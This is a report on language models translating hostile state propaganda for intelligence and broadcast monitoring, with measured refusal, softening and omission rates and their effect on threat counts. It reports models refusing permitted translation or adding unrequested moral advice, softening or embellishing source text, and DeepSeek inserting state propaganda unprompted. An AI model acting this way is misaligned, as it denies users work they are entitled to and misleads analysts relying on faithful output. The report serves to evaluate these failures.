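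Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model moves too far from its earlier version. The formula no longer includes the reference translation, so fidelity matters only if it raises the score. Raters who know Dutch and check every phrase will mark down "more and more", but raters who read only the French may well prefer it. Leventhal notes that natural reading can outrank exactness unless the prompt asks for a literal translation.

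The same formula applies to softening and refusal if raters prefer answers without abuse. A model could then learn both to soften an insult and to exaggerate a trend, because raters liked both results.

Actual products don't always fit neatly into one of the two formulas. *Translation in the Wild* (Balashov, 2025) asks why language models translate so well without the translation training that dedicated systems receive. But a dedicated system built from a general model may have had both general and translation training, and a buyer would need to ask which came last and how much of it there was.

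### Why older translation systems also embellished

The first goal doesn't guarantee fidelity either. The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*, which probably dates from 2021, describes a commercial neural system that turned a Spanish sentence meaning "He didn't comment" into an English one saying that the man was making it clear to everyone who would listen that he would never take a side in public. An analyst could have read this as a deliberate policy of neutrality.

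GDELT found such embellishments "surprisingly common" in the best commercial systems. Larger models rewrote the source more than smaller and simpler ones did. Values training is an unlikely cause, because these were dedicated translation systems from before the spread of chat assistants.

This weakens the claim in the later GDELT Project post that translation systems were neutral and transparent before language models. Those earlier systems attempted whatever text they received, but they could still change its meaning. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, argues that translations by neural networks are ideological in many of the same ways as human ones. If so, replacing an assistant with a dedicated translation system may reduce refusals without making the translation neutral.

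There is a mathematical reason to expect fluency to cause problems. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) call a system perfectly natural if nobody could tell its output as a whole from text originally written in the target language. They define A(N) as the highest accuracy any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N.

Raising N only rules systems out, so the accuracy of the best remaining system, A(N), can only stay level or fall. Accuracy and naturalness conflict when the most accurate system's output differs from ordinary text in the target language, which Flamich and colleagues argue is nearly always the case. In their example, the German *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* can be translated as "My teacher is nice", which sounds natural but loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, or as "My female teacher is nice", which keeps that fact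 but sounds odd.

Accuracy and naturalness conflict only when a system is already close to the best possible. A poor system can improve both at once, which fits Carroll's 1966 finding that clumsier translations were also less accurate. Modern systems are much closer to the limit, so making their translations smoother is more likely to sacrifice some accuracy.

Much propaganda doesn't resemble ordinary English, which makes it hard for a system pushed towards natural prose to translate faithfully. Such a system might replace the stiff "The General Staff will not answer for the consequences" with a different stern warning. Flamich and colleagues also mention that a developer might remove slurs from the texts that define natural language. A faithful translation of an insult would then count as unnatural, and the developer's values would affect translations through the system's standard of fluency.

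In the GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism Vs FBIS/BBCM*, Leetaru argues that AI developers increasingly put fluency before fidelity because they serve consumers rather than analysts. The difference between "no" and "never" can matter to an analyst. The post does not measure this trend. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) reports, however, that recent data from the WMT machine translation conference, used to evaluate automatic scoring methods, favour methods that emphasise accuracy. This suggests that researchers still value accuracy, even if users reward smooth text.

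### Different meanings on repeated runs

The GDELT Project post also describes translations whose meaning changed each time the system ran, "from 'grain' to 'gas' to 'weapons'". The post doesn't give the source sentence, the system's name or a date, so nobody can repeat the test.

The outputs that GDELT did publish vary less dramatically. For a *More Experiments With LLM Translation* post about government texts, PaLM translated an official Chinese speech three times. An ancient gilt bronze silkworm in the first version became a "Silk-making Machine" in the third. In two versions, an envoy's mission to open up unknown regions became the "Journey to the West", the title of a famous Chinese novel about a different traveler.

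ChatGPT's versions of the beauty salon story also differed. One joined two internet users' comments into a single sentence, so a reader would have credited one person with both opinions. In a propaganda report, the same error could attribute a commentator's threat to a minister.

These differences arise because a language model produces a translation one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. Most services pick partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power 1/T.

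PaLM ran at a temperature of 0.2, so each word's probability was raised to the fifth power. A word that would otherwise be 1.2 times as likely as an alternative became about 2.5 times as likely. The model would still choose the alternative fairly often. It would then have to continue from that word, so the rest of the sentence might change too.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely token every time, but this doesn't guarantee identical results. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues study how much hosted models vary under settings that users expect to be deterministic in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. The results can vary partly because providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can alter tiny rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these errors can change which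 one the model chooses. According to *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026), researchers had done little work as of January 2026 on how this variation affects translation.

Poor input makes wrong guesses more likely. In the GDELT Project's *Translating Television News From Across The World*, several versions of Gemini 2.5 translated a badly garbled computer transcript of Chinese television news about an attack in the Red Sea. All of them correctly translated a meaningless name as Maersk, the shipping company, where Google Translate had produced "Malaysian Aviation Institute". But the fastest version also added a made-up name for the ship.

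GDELT found no invented details from the two versions that reasoned before answering. But one described the ship as "US-flagged", where the transcript has only garbled characters, and the other left that detail out. An attack on a US-flagged ship could have different consequences from an attack on another country's ship.

### Telling the causes apart

The cause of a bad translation can rarely be identified from a single example. If a model translates "our missiles will burn their harbour" as "our missiles could burn their harbour", it may be softening a threat, or it may mistranslate that verb form in every context. A tester could have the model translate the threat and a harmless sentence with the same grammar, such as "our builders will repair their harbour", many times each. If "will" becomes "could" only in the threat, values training is the likelier cause. If it changes equally often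 in both, the tester should check the model's command of the language.

| Likely cause | Failures it best explains | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A separate safety filter | Blocked output, sometimes on only some runs | Different filter settings |
| Values training | Refusals, political corrections and some softening | Further training on translation, or a dedicated model |
| Fluency and training data | Sharpening, embellishment and lost stock phrases | A request for literal wording, and a comparison with the source |
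| Chance in choosing words | Different meanings on repeated runs | A lower temperature, and a comparison of several runs |

The wrong remedy could leave the error in place. A change to PaLM's filter would have let the haircut story through, but there is no reason to think it would have restored "several times" in the article about Mali. Lowering the temperature might not have helped there either. If "more and more" was already ChatGPT's most likely choice, a lower temperature would have made it repeat the mistake more often.

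## How often do refusals and distortions occur when measured?

Measured refusal rates range from a fraction of 1% for ordinary sentences to 63% for prompts written to provoke a refusal. Softening and quiet omission are harder to count, and most of the evidence on them comes from tasks other than translation. None of these figures is an error rate for translating state propaganda, although some are better approximations than others.

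### Refusals to translate abusive posts

*Translate, then Detect* comes closest to measuring refusals in the translation of hostile propaganda, because its models were translating and many of the texts were abusive. The test material was about 127,000 comments and posts, mostly from social media and online discussions. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rates varied so much between languages that the researchers needed three separate scales to chart them. The rates fell in every language after the model was further trained on translation.

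A program called Minos identified the refusals, more reliably in some languages than in others. People checked up to 5% of the outputs it had flagged, with at least ten from each dataset. All the German and Thai outputs they checked were real refusals, but only 75% of the Malayalam ones and 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were. A count that included the false refusals in Arabic would therefore be too high. The finding that retraining removed the refusals is based on these same small samples.

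The experiment also provides indirect evidence about softening. The researchers ran the translations through programs that score English text for abuse, then calculated how often an abusive post scored higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. For Spanish posts translated by GPT-4o, the best program reached 0.91, compared with 0.92 for the best program run on the original Spanish. So the translations kept enough hostility for a program to distinguish the two kinds of post. But this measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it might not have changed if GPT-4o had made every abusive post slightly milder.

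Abusive posts also differ from government threats. "The General Staff will not answer for the consequences" contains no abusive words, so a model that refuses slurs might translate it. A speech that calls a neighbouring people vermin might cause more refusals than these posts did. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its rates may not apply to the larger models a monitoring service would use.

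For ordinary text, refusals were rare even in older models. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned an empty response for 109 sentences from a standard translation test, or 0.55% of its translations, and PaLM 2 for 23, or 0.12%. The researchers checked all of these sentences and found that they touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, manslaughter, drugs or explosives. The target language also mattered. A sentence about an apartment exploding as an official arrived was translated correctly into Polish but triggered a content filter when translated into Czech.

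Even these low averages would concern a monitoring service. At GPT-3.5's rate, a service translating 10,000 sentences a day would lose 55, and these would tend to be sentences about killings and explosions.

Newer models also seem to refuse few translation requests, at least when the text is harmless. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3, by asking each to translate a recipe into the language of the user's "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. The requests were written in 17 languages and each combination was repeated ten times, which produced 15,680 responses. DeepSeek v4 Flash, from a Chinese developer, and Claude refused most often, but still rarely.

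The experiment used a recipe, which gives a model no reason to refuse, so we can't predict from it how the same models would handle a threat. But it does show a different risk, because the models often guessed which language the user meant, most commonly Russian, and many responses gave no reason for the choice. GPT-5 and Claude asked for clarification more often than the others. If a broadcast mentioned "the enemy" without naming a country, a model that guessed in the same way might add one to the translation.

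### Does the speaker's politics affect the translation?

Political texts are closer to propaganda than recipes or social media posts are. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses European Parliament speeches in 21 languages to test whether translation quality varies with the speaker's party.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) looks at party texts across 420 language pairs. Models that assigned a low probability to a party's texts before being trained to follow instructions translated those texts less well after that training. This suggests that the problem begins with the text a model first learns from. A monitoring service might therefore get better translations of a large state broadcaster, whose phrases are common online, than of a small armed group. But a lower quality score doesn't show whether a translation was milder than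 the original, harsher or just clumsy.

Two other studies looked at political slant. According to Gorovaia and colleagues, Levit and colleagues (2025) found a left-wing slant in translations from Hebrew into English and a right-wing slant in translations from English into Hebrew, though not consistently across models. Smirnov (2026) found that a translation of a controversial civil-society document could lend it legitimacy or undermine it, depending on whether the source was in Russian or Ukrainian. This is close to the kind of distortion an analyst would worry about, but a single document can't provide an error rate.

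### Refusals to rewrite hate speech

Models refuse to work with hate speech more often when researchers ask for something other than a translation. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the abuse from hateful posts while keeping the meaning. They used about 47,000 English posts from three collections. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7%, for Qwen3 30B on one collection, to 32.5%, for Mixtral 8x7B on another. Mixtral refused only 3.7% of the posts in the third collection, so the rate depended heavily on the text as well as the model.

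These figures also include answers in which the model rewrote the post but added moral advice. A monitoring service would need to count these answers separately from refusals, because the added advice is harder to spot.

The researchers divided each subject's share of the refusals by its share of all the posts. A ratio above 1 means that models refused posts on that subject more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. If 10% of all the posts had mentioned nationality, about 16% of the refused posts would have.

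Hostile propaganda is often about nationality, religion and politics, so these ratios are a bad sign for a monitoring service. But they don't adjust for how abusive the posts were. Models refused the more abusive posts more often, and posts about nationality may have been more abusive. Swear words had less effect. In the collection with the highest refusal rates, only about 20% of the refused posts contained any, so a speech in formal language might still be refused.

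The language of the post also made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini refused 0.44% of Chinese posts, while Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish ones. The posts differed between languages, so the researchers translated one English collection into Chinese, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite it and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. GPT-4o-mini may be less cautious in Chinese, or translating the posts into Chinese may have made them milder.

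A broadcast monitor has to preserve abuse in translation rather than remove it. A model that refuses to clean up an insult might be even more likely to refuse to translate it into English. But a translation request may look more routine than a request about hate speech, so a model might refuse it less often. Im and colleagues did not compare the two requests on the same posts, so their rates don't show which one models refuse more often.

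### Refusals to answer political questions

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. The rest came from questions that are sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries. They also tested a simpler version of each question, which named only the topics and asked whether the model could answer questions about them.

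| Model | Refused the full prompt | Partly refused it | Refused when given only the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 19% | 9% | 2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 26% | 22% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 3% | 3% |

The models refused far less often when they saw only the topics, which suggests that most refusals depended on what the prompt said or asked, not just on its sensitive subject. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is less informative because 87% of its answers in that column were irrelevant or meaningless.

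The rates in the second column are probably much higher than a newsroom would see. The researchers had a language model turn the censored material into direct requests meant to reliably trigger the models' safeguards. Answering a political question is also a different task from translation, because a translator reports someone else's words. A model could refuse to argue that a government is illegitimate and still translate a minister who says so. These results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many broadcasts a model would refuse.

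### When a model leaves something out

A model can also answer but leave out something important. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both refusals and omissions in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They prompted 14 models with "Tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages the model supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

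Omissions were harder to identify because there was no agreed list of what an answer should contain, so the researchers compared the models' answers with each other. If an accusation that a politician had committed a particular crime appeared in at least 80% of the models' answers, for example, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. One group contained 310 politicians from developed countries with at least one accusation that met this threshold. GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of them.

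Models that refused often were rarely the ones that omitted the most. Wenxiaoyan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese politicians but often left out information about them that other models included. Counting only refusals would have missed these omissions. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most when the question was in Russian or concerned someone born in Russia, so testing only in English would have understated their refusals.

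Some of the omissions may be harmless, because models with high omission rates tended to give shorter answers, which have to leave something out. The 80% rule also counts the majority view as correct, and most of the models were Western. For China, the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 politicians, too few for a firm comparison.

The models were writing from memory, whereas a translator has a source text that contains everything the translation should include. A tester could therefore count a translation's omissions directly, without asking other models what was missing.

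### How much does a model soften the wording?

The best measurement of softening is still the paraphrasing experiment by Ferrara and colleagues. Raters placed the original sentences and GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases in four categories, from 1 (formal or polite) to 4 (taboo). When paraphrased, derogatory sentences (category 3) fell by an average of 0.87. Taboo sentences fell by 1.7, usually becoming informal or derogatory.

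Part of this drop may come from the scale itself. A sentence in the top category can't move up, so any inconsistency between ratings will pull the average down. The same effect may be why polite sentences rose by 0.16. A fall of 1.7 categories is probably too large to explain this way, but the experiment had no human paraphrases for comparison, and people might also use milder words when asked to rephrase an insult.

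GPT-4o-mini may soften translations less than paraphrases, because a translation can often use a direct equivalent for an insult, while a paraphrase has to replace it with different words.

### Abuse that was not in the source

Translation systems can also add abuse. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, measured this in NLLB, a dedicated translation model from Meta. They translated 472,991 short English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages and searched the translations for words on lists of abusive terms. They found no such words in the English sentences.

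Between 0% and 5% of translations contained added abuse, depending on the language, and the rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The 5% upper limit is partly a result of the method, because the researchers excluded languages with higher rates, blaming faulty word lists. People checked the method in eight languages and found that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of translations in five of them.

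Some of the errors were mistranslations, as when the model turned the English word "gangly" into a Catalan word meaning "bastard". In other cases, it added a vulgar word with no counterpart in the English. An analyst who saw such a word in a translated government statement could mistake it for a deliberate insult.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from a 2022 model translating out of English, while British and American services translate mostly into English. The test sentences were also largely about personal identity, and some expressed hatred of a group. The method counted only added abuse, so it could not detect insults the model had removed.

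### Models that repeat a state's own line

Some models add a government's claims to their answers. In February 2026 Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service published tests of DeepSeek. When testers asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek only vaguely acknowledged international concern, then added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. The service warned that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers" on Estonian security.

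If a model added that sentence to its translation of a Russian broadcast, an analyst might think Moscow had praised China's diplomacy. But the Estonian testers asked DeepSeek questions, and a translation request is less likely to prompt an opinion. A few striking answers also can't show how often DeepSeek behaves this way.

Answers also vary with the language of the question. Underreported China describes an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome, which asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. The English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of DeepSeek's Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims or contained misleading details.

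Huang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of language on a larger scale in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They wrote 1,200 questions from news stories, removed names and dates, and put them to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. DeepSeek-R1 gave more answers containing Chinese state propaganda than o3-mini-high. These answers were most common in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and almost absent in English.

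The researchers counted an answer as propaganda if GPT-4o gave it even 1 out of 3 on any of five features, including slogans and choice of sources. In a pilot test, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time. The researchers worked for Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, which have a particular interest in Chinese propaganda, but they applied the same rules to both models.

It is hard to say which of these results would apply to translation, because the question and answer in the experiment were usually in the same language. A model translating a Chinese broadcast reads Chinese but writes English. It might behave as it does in English, or the Chinese source might bring out the same slogans as a Chinese question.

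Further training may not remove the problem. In a study for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, researchers at the China Media Project tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of Chinese "information guidance". A dedicated translation model built on one of these models could therefore carry some of it.

Models can learn propaganda without developers adding it deliberately. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a 2026 *Nature* article on how state media get into training text. The researchers found material scripted by China's Publicity Department in widely used collections of this text. Commercial models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, which suggests that they had learned from it.

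The *Nature* researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. In countries with more state control of the media, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Other differences between the countries might explain part of this pattern. The researchers suspect that ordinary training caused it and that governments did not set out to manipulate the models.

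A model trained on a lot of state media may recognise a government's stock phrases and translate them consistently, but it may also supply the usual phrase when the broadcaster has used a new one. That would hide the kind of change that alerted FBIS researchers to China's warnings to Vietnam.

### The missing test

No controlled test of how language models translate state propaganda has turned up, although one may exist. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists 15 datasets of abusive language, grouped by three tasks: rewriting abuse as neutral text, detecting it, and testing whether a model produces it. None of these tasks requires a model to keep a text's hostility when translating it. The existing experiments each cover only part of the question.

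| Study | Task | Was the text hostile? | Did people rate changes in tone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Translate, then Detect* | Translation | Often | No |
| Gorovaia and colleagues | Translation | No | No |
| Im and colleagues | Removing abuse | Yes | No |
| Yadav and colleagues | Answering questions | Often | No |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Paraphrasing | Often | Yes |

A better test would start with real broadcasts and articles. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles that includes opposing accounts of the same events. On the 2014 referendum in Crimea, for instance, the Russian articles report 96.77% support, while the Ukrainian ones treat the vote as a violation of international law. Translating both would show whether a model softens one side more than the other. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) sorts Russian claims about Ukraine into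 five clusters, which could help testers avoid choosing too many passages on one theme.

To separate softening from poor grammar, each hostile passage would need a neutral partner with a similar structure and length. The threat to Port Varo might have this one:

> The Port Authority announces that if the contractors in Port Varo deliver one more late shipment, our inspectors will close their warehouse until the spring.

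Both sentences contain a speaker, a condition and a promise.

The testers would give the passages to a general assistant, a version of the same model with further training on translation, and a separate translation system. Professional translators would translate them too, because people also soften insults and make mistakes. Each model would translate every passage at least ten times, at the settings a monitoring service would use. The testers would count refusals and empty answers separately from translations.

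Bilingual raters would then judge the translations without knowing who or what had produced them. Some would score single passages in either language for force and contempt, without seeing the other version. Others would compare each translation with its source, looking for changes of speaker, omissions and additions.

Models would be cheaper raters than people but less dependable. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) reports that Llama-2-13B refused to evaluate 4.97% of a set of translations because the source texts contained swear words. Most of the swearing only expressed anger at an event. In the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, human experts found that derogatory sentences had softened by 0.87 of a category. Qwen 2.5 14B's ratings showed a softening of only 0.38, so a tester who relied on them would have missed more than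 half of the change.

The testers could calculate softening as follows:

> D = (change in force of hostile passages) − (change in force of neutral passages)

Suppose raters score force from 1 to 7. In a model's translations, hostile passages fall from 6.0 to 5.2 and neutral ones from 2.0 to 1.9. D is then −0.8 − (−0.1), or −0.7. If the professional translators' D is −0.2 on the same passages, the model has softened the hostile passages by an extra 0.5 points. Subtracting the translators' D also helps correct for the most hostile passages having little room to move up the scale.

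Because D is an average, serious errors can cancel out. D will be zero if a model softens half of the threats and sharpens the other half by the same amount. The testers should also report how many passages the model softened, how many it sharpened, and how often the translation of a single passage changed meaning between runs.

The number of passages matters most for rare errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n unrelated passages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 1% and n is 300. So a model that made no serious errors in 300 passages could still plausibly make one in every hundred. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 passages without an error. Running 300 passages ten times each would not be enough, because the model might fail on a kind of threat that none of the 300 contains.

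## Who now uses language models for monitoring, and what would their errors do to a threat assessment?

The CIA and at least one large media project already use language models to process foreign news. It is harder to show that models have replaced human monitors. BBC Monitoring has lost many staff, but the BBC has mostly blamed its finances.

### The CIA's open-source work

From 1974 the American public could read many of the translations FBIS made for officials. The CIA ended this access on 31 December 2013. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*, a CIA spokesman said that the feed was outdated and too expensive to update, and that machine translation was now "readily available to individuals on the Internet". The agency kept translating foreign news for the government, so it was suggesting that scholars and journalists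 use machine translation in place of the feed, without saying that its own officials could rely on it.

In October 2015 the Open Source Center became the Open Source Enterprise, part of the CIA's new Directorate of Digital Innovation (Federation of American Scientists, *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*, 2015). Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation from 2019 to early 2024, writes in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) that the CIA uses AI to sort, transcribe and translate large amounts of material. A language model in its OSIRIS system then summarises open-source reports and answers analysts' questions about them. An analyst might therefore be reading a model's summary of a machine translation of a computer transcript, and any of the three could contain an error.

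Ewbank adds that this work relied mainly on human expertise and labour until a few years earlier. So machines have taken over part of the job, but she gives no staff numbers, and the linguists may have moved to other tasks.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists language translation among the areas they covered. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards and flag trends for analysts to review.

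A program that flags trends in translated text influences which items an analyst reads, even if, as Ellis said, these tools would not do the analysts' thinking. A mistranslation could therefore keep an analyst from seeing a threat at all.

### Cuts at BBC Monitoring

The British government stopped paying for BBC Monitoring in 2013 and left the BBC to fund it from the television licence fee. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee, the service's annual budget was £15 million at the time. It had fallen to £13.5 million by 2016–17, and the BBC planned to cut it to £9.4 million the following year. In July 2016 the BBC announced that about 100 of the service's 320 jobs would go.

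The BBC also promised to invest in new technology to handle the growing volume of foreign media. Lord Campbell, a former member of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, told the MPs that technology should add to what the monitors could do. Some staff feared in 2016 that machines would replace them and saw the technology as "an opportunity to take out 99 posts", but the committee attributed the cuts to the change in funding.

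The technology that followed was meant to help monitors find material. The University of Edinburgh's *SUMMA delivers a state-of-the-art media monitoring system* (2019) describes a platform, built with the BBC and other partners, that transcribed broadcasts in nine languages and translated them into English. BBC Monitoring used a prototype of the platform's transcription engine to make recordings searchable, so a monitor could look for a minister's name without listening to the whole programme.

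IBC reports that a later round of World Service savings included jobs at BBC Monitoring, and that the World Service blamed licence fee freezes, inflation and the cost of digital upkeep. In April 2026 the BBC announced its biggest round of redundancies in almost 15 years, as part of a plan to save £500 million. The acting director-general blamed "significant financial pressures" (Euronews, 2026). None of these announcements is evidence that a language model has taken over a monitor's work, though managers short of money may find cheap translation attractive.

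### The argument over military linguists

*The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in 2026, warns British and American forces against using AI to make up for a shortage of linguists. It predicts that the work of military linguists in both countries will change "sooner rather than later", but doesn't identify a unit that has replaced its linguists with software.

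Monterey County Now's *Force Reduction* reports that the US Defense Language Institute faced a $30 million budget cut and had fewer instructors while the Army was planning a wider reorganisation. But the Air Force was still training linguists for intelligence work in May 2026, when it invited intelligence specialists to see changes to the course (Mota, 2026, *Air Force hosts Cryptologic Language Analyst Convention*).

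Software has clearly taken over some other military translation. DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use* describes an Army institute that teaches officers from Latin America in Spanish. Its staff used to need a year to translate the materials for an 11-month course. In 2025 they did it in a few weeks with software from LILT, which the Pentagon has since hired to supply translation to forces worldwide. Course materials are easier to translate than propaganda because their author is on the same side as the translator and can answer questions.

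Several of the institute's objections to AI concern work that monitors don't do, such as training allied soldiers or interpreting a suspect's gestures during an interrogation. Some of its evidence is also old, such as the failures of machine translation in the Bosnian War of the 1990s, long before neural translation systems existed.

### What $54,000 buys

The GDELT Project has published the best account of a change of translator, though it replaced one machine with another. It used to translate only ten of the archive's nearly 300 television channels with Google Translate because of the cost and limits of older systems. According to the GDELT Project's *A Transformative New Chapter*, Gemini had translated all 2.4 million transcribed non-English broadcasts by January 2026 for $53,866, while Google Translate would have cost more than $760,000. GDELT now translates new broadcasts from every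 monitored channel each day.

The broadcasts total 1.2 million hours, so the translation cost about 4.5 cents an hour. At the BBC monitors' pace, more than 13,000 people would have needed a year to get through the archive, so without Gemini most of these broadcasts would probably have gone untranslated.

The GDELT Project has since gone beyond translation. Its *Using Gemini To Catalog A Year Of Ukraine TV News Coverage* describes how Gemini listed 345,000 stories from eight Belarusian, Iranian, Russian and Ukrainian channels for $1,190. According to *GDELT's Today's Media Trends*, Gemini 3 also writes a daily analysis of the themes on each channel, with links back to the broadcasts. This is a cheap version of what Harold Graves hoped to do by hand in 1941, but Gemini could make the same mistake about thousands of stories at once.

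### Models made for governments

Some developers now sell governments versions of their models that refuse fewer requests. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* states that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at languages and dialects that matter to national security. It lists threat assessment as a possible use.

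Anthropic promises fewer refusals for classified material, but its announcement gives no refusal rates. Hostile radio broadcasts aren't classified, so a buyer would need to test whether the models also refuse less often to translate threats and insults.

A government can also lose access to a model. Early in 2026 Anthropic declined to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. According to Defense One, Ellis said in April, while the company was challenging the decision, that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI and that the agency wanted several suppliers.

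Having several suppliers protects an agency from losing its only translator, but it makes broadcasts harder to compare from month to month. If the models differ in how often they refuse or soften hostile text, analysts can mistake a change of supplier for a change in foreign propaganda.

### What goes missing

An item can matter even if nobody recognises its importance when it arrives. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, BBC Monitoring translated reports about harvests in several Soviet republics, particularly of soft and forest fruit. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research body, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that these reports gave his colleagues their first indication of how extensive the radiation damage was. Reports of a shortage of hospital beds in Poland were another sign of its extent.

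A model would probably translate a report about berry harvests, but it might refuse one about deaths in a hospital. An analyst assembling the evidence would then have the report on the harvests but not the one on the deaths, and might underestimate the accident's severity.

Repeated broadcasts give some protection against missing a threat. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of refusing to translate a threat, and three stations carry the same one. If the refusals were independent, the chance of losing all three copies would be 0.08³, or about 1 in 2,000. They probably aren't independent, because the stations may use the same words and the same model translates them all. In the worst case, the chance of losing all three stays at 8%.

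Softened items reach the analyst, but they may not look worth reading. If a model translates the threat to Port Varo as an expression of concern, a program that sorts items by urgency might place it below a trade dispute. A model that softens one side more than the other could also make the analyst misjudge who is provoking whom. If it softened the General Staff's broadcasts and translated Port Varo's angry replies faithfully, Port Varo would look like the aggressor.

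### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how these losses affect a count. A monitoring service receives 10,000 items a day, of which 500 are hostile. The number that register as hostile in English is:

> R = H × (1 − r) × (1 − s)

- H is the number of hostile items that the stations broadcast.
- r is the share of them that the model refuses.
- s is the share of the rest that the model softens so much that they no longer count as hostile.

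On an ordinary day, the model refuses to translate 8% of the hostile items and softens 10% of the others. When a crisis begins, the number of hostile items doubles and the refusal rate rises to 20%.

| | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile items broadcast | 500 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 40 | 200 |
| Softened | 46 | 80 |
| Registered as hostile | 414 | 720 |

The real number of hostile items doubles, but the count rises by only 74%, so an alarm set to trigger when the count doubles would not go off.

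Softening lowers both counts but doesn't affect the percentage increase, because its rate stays at 10%. The error in the trend comes entirely from the change in refusals. A service could therefore follow trends using a model with a high but steady error rate, and be misled by a more accurate model whose error rate changes.

Language models might well refuse to translate more broadcasts in a crisis if broadcasters become more abusive as tension grows. But official threats are often formal, so the number of refusals might hardly change.

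How much this matters depends on the rates. The table shows what an analyst would see in each case if the number of hostile items doubled and softening stayed the same.

| Refusals before | Refusals in the crisis | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 99% |
| 8% | 8% | 100% |
| 8% | 20% | 74% |
| 8% | 54% | None |

The refusal rates measured for ordinary sentences are so low that even doubling them barely changes the trend. The rate for state propaganda is unknown, so the calculation shows that refusals could be a problem, but not how large a problem.

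### Changes that never happened

A change of model can also create a false trend. Suppose the stations broadcast 500 hostile items every day, and the service replaces a model that refuses 20% of them with one that refuses 8%. If both models soften 10% of the items they translate, the daily count of hostile items rises from 360 to 414, or by 15%. An analyst who didn't know about the new model could report that the other government had become more hostile.

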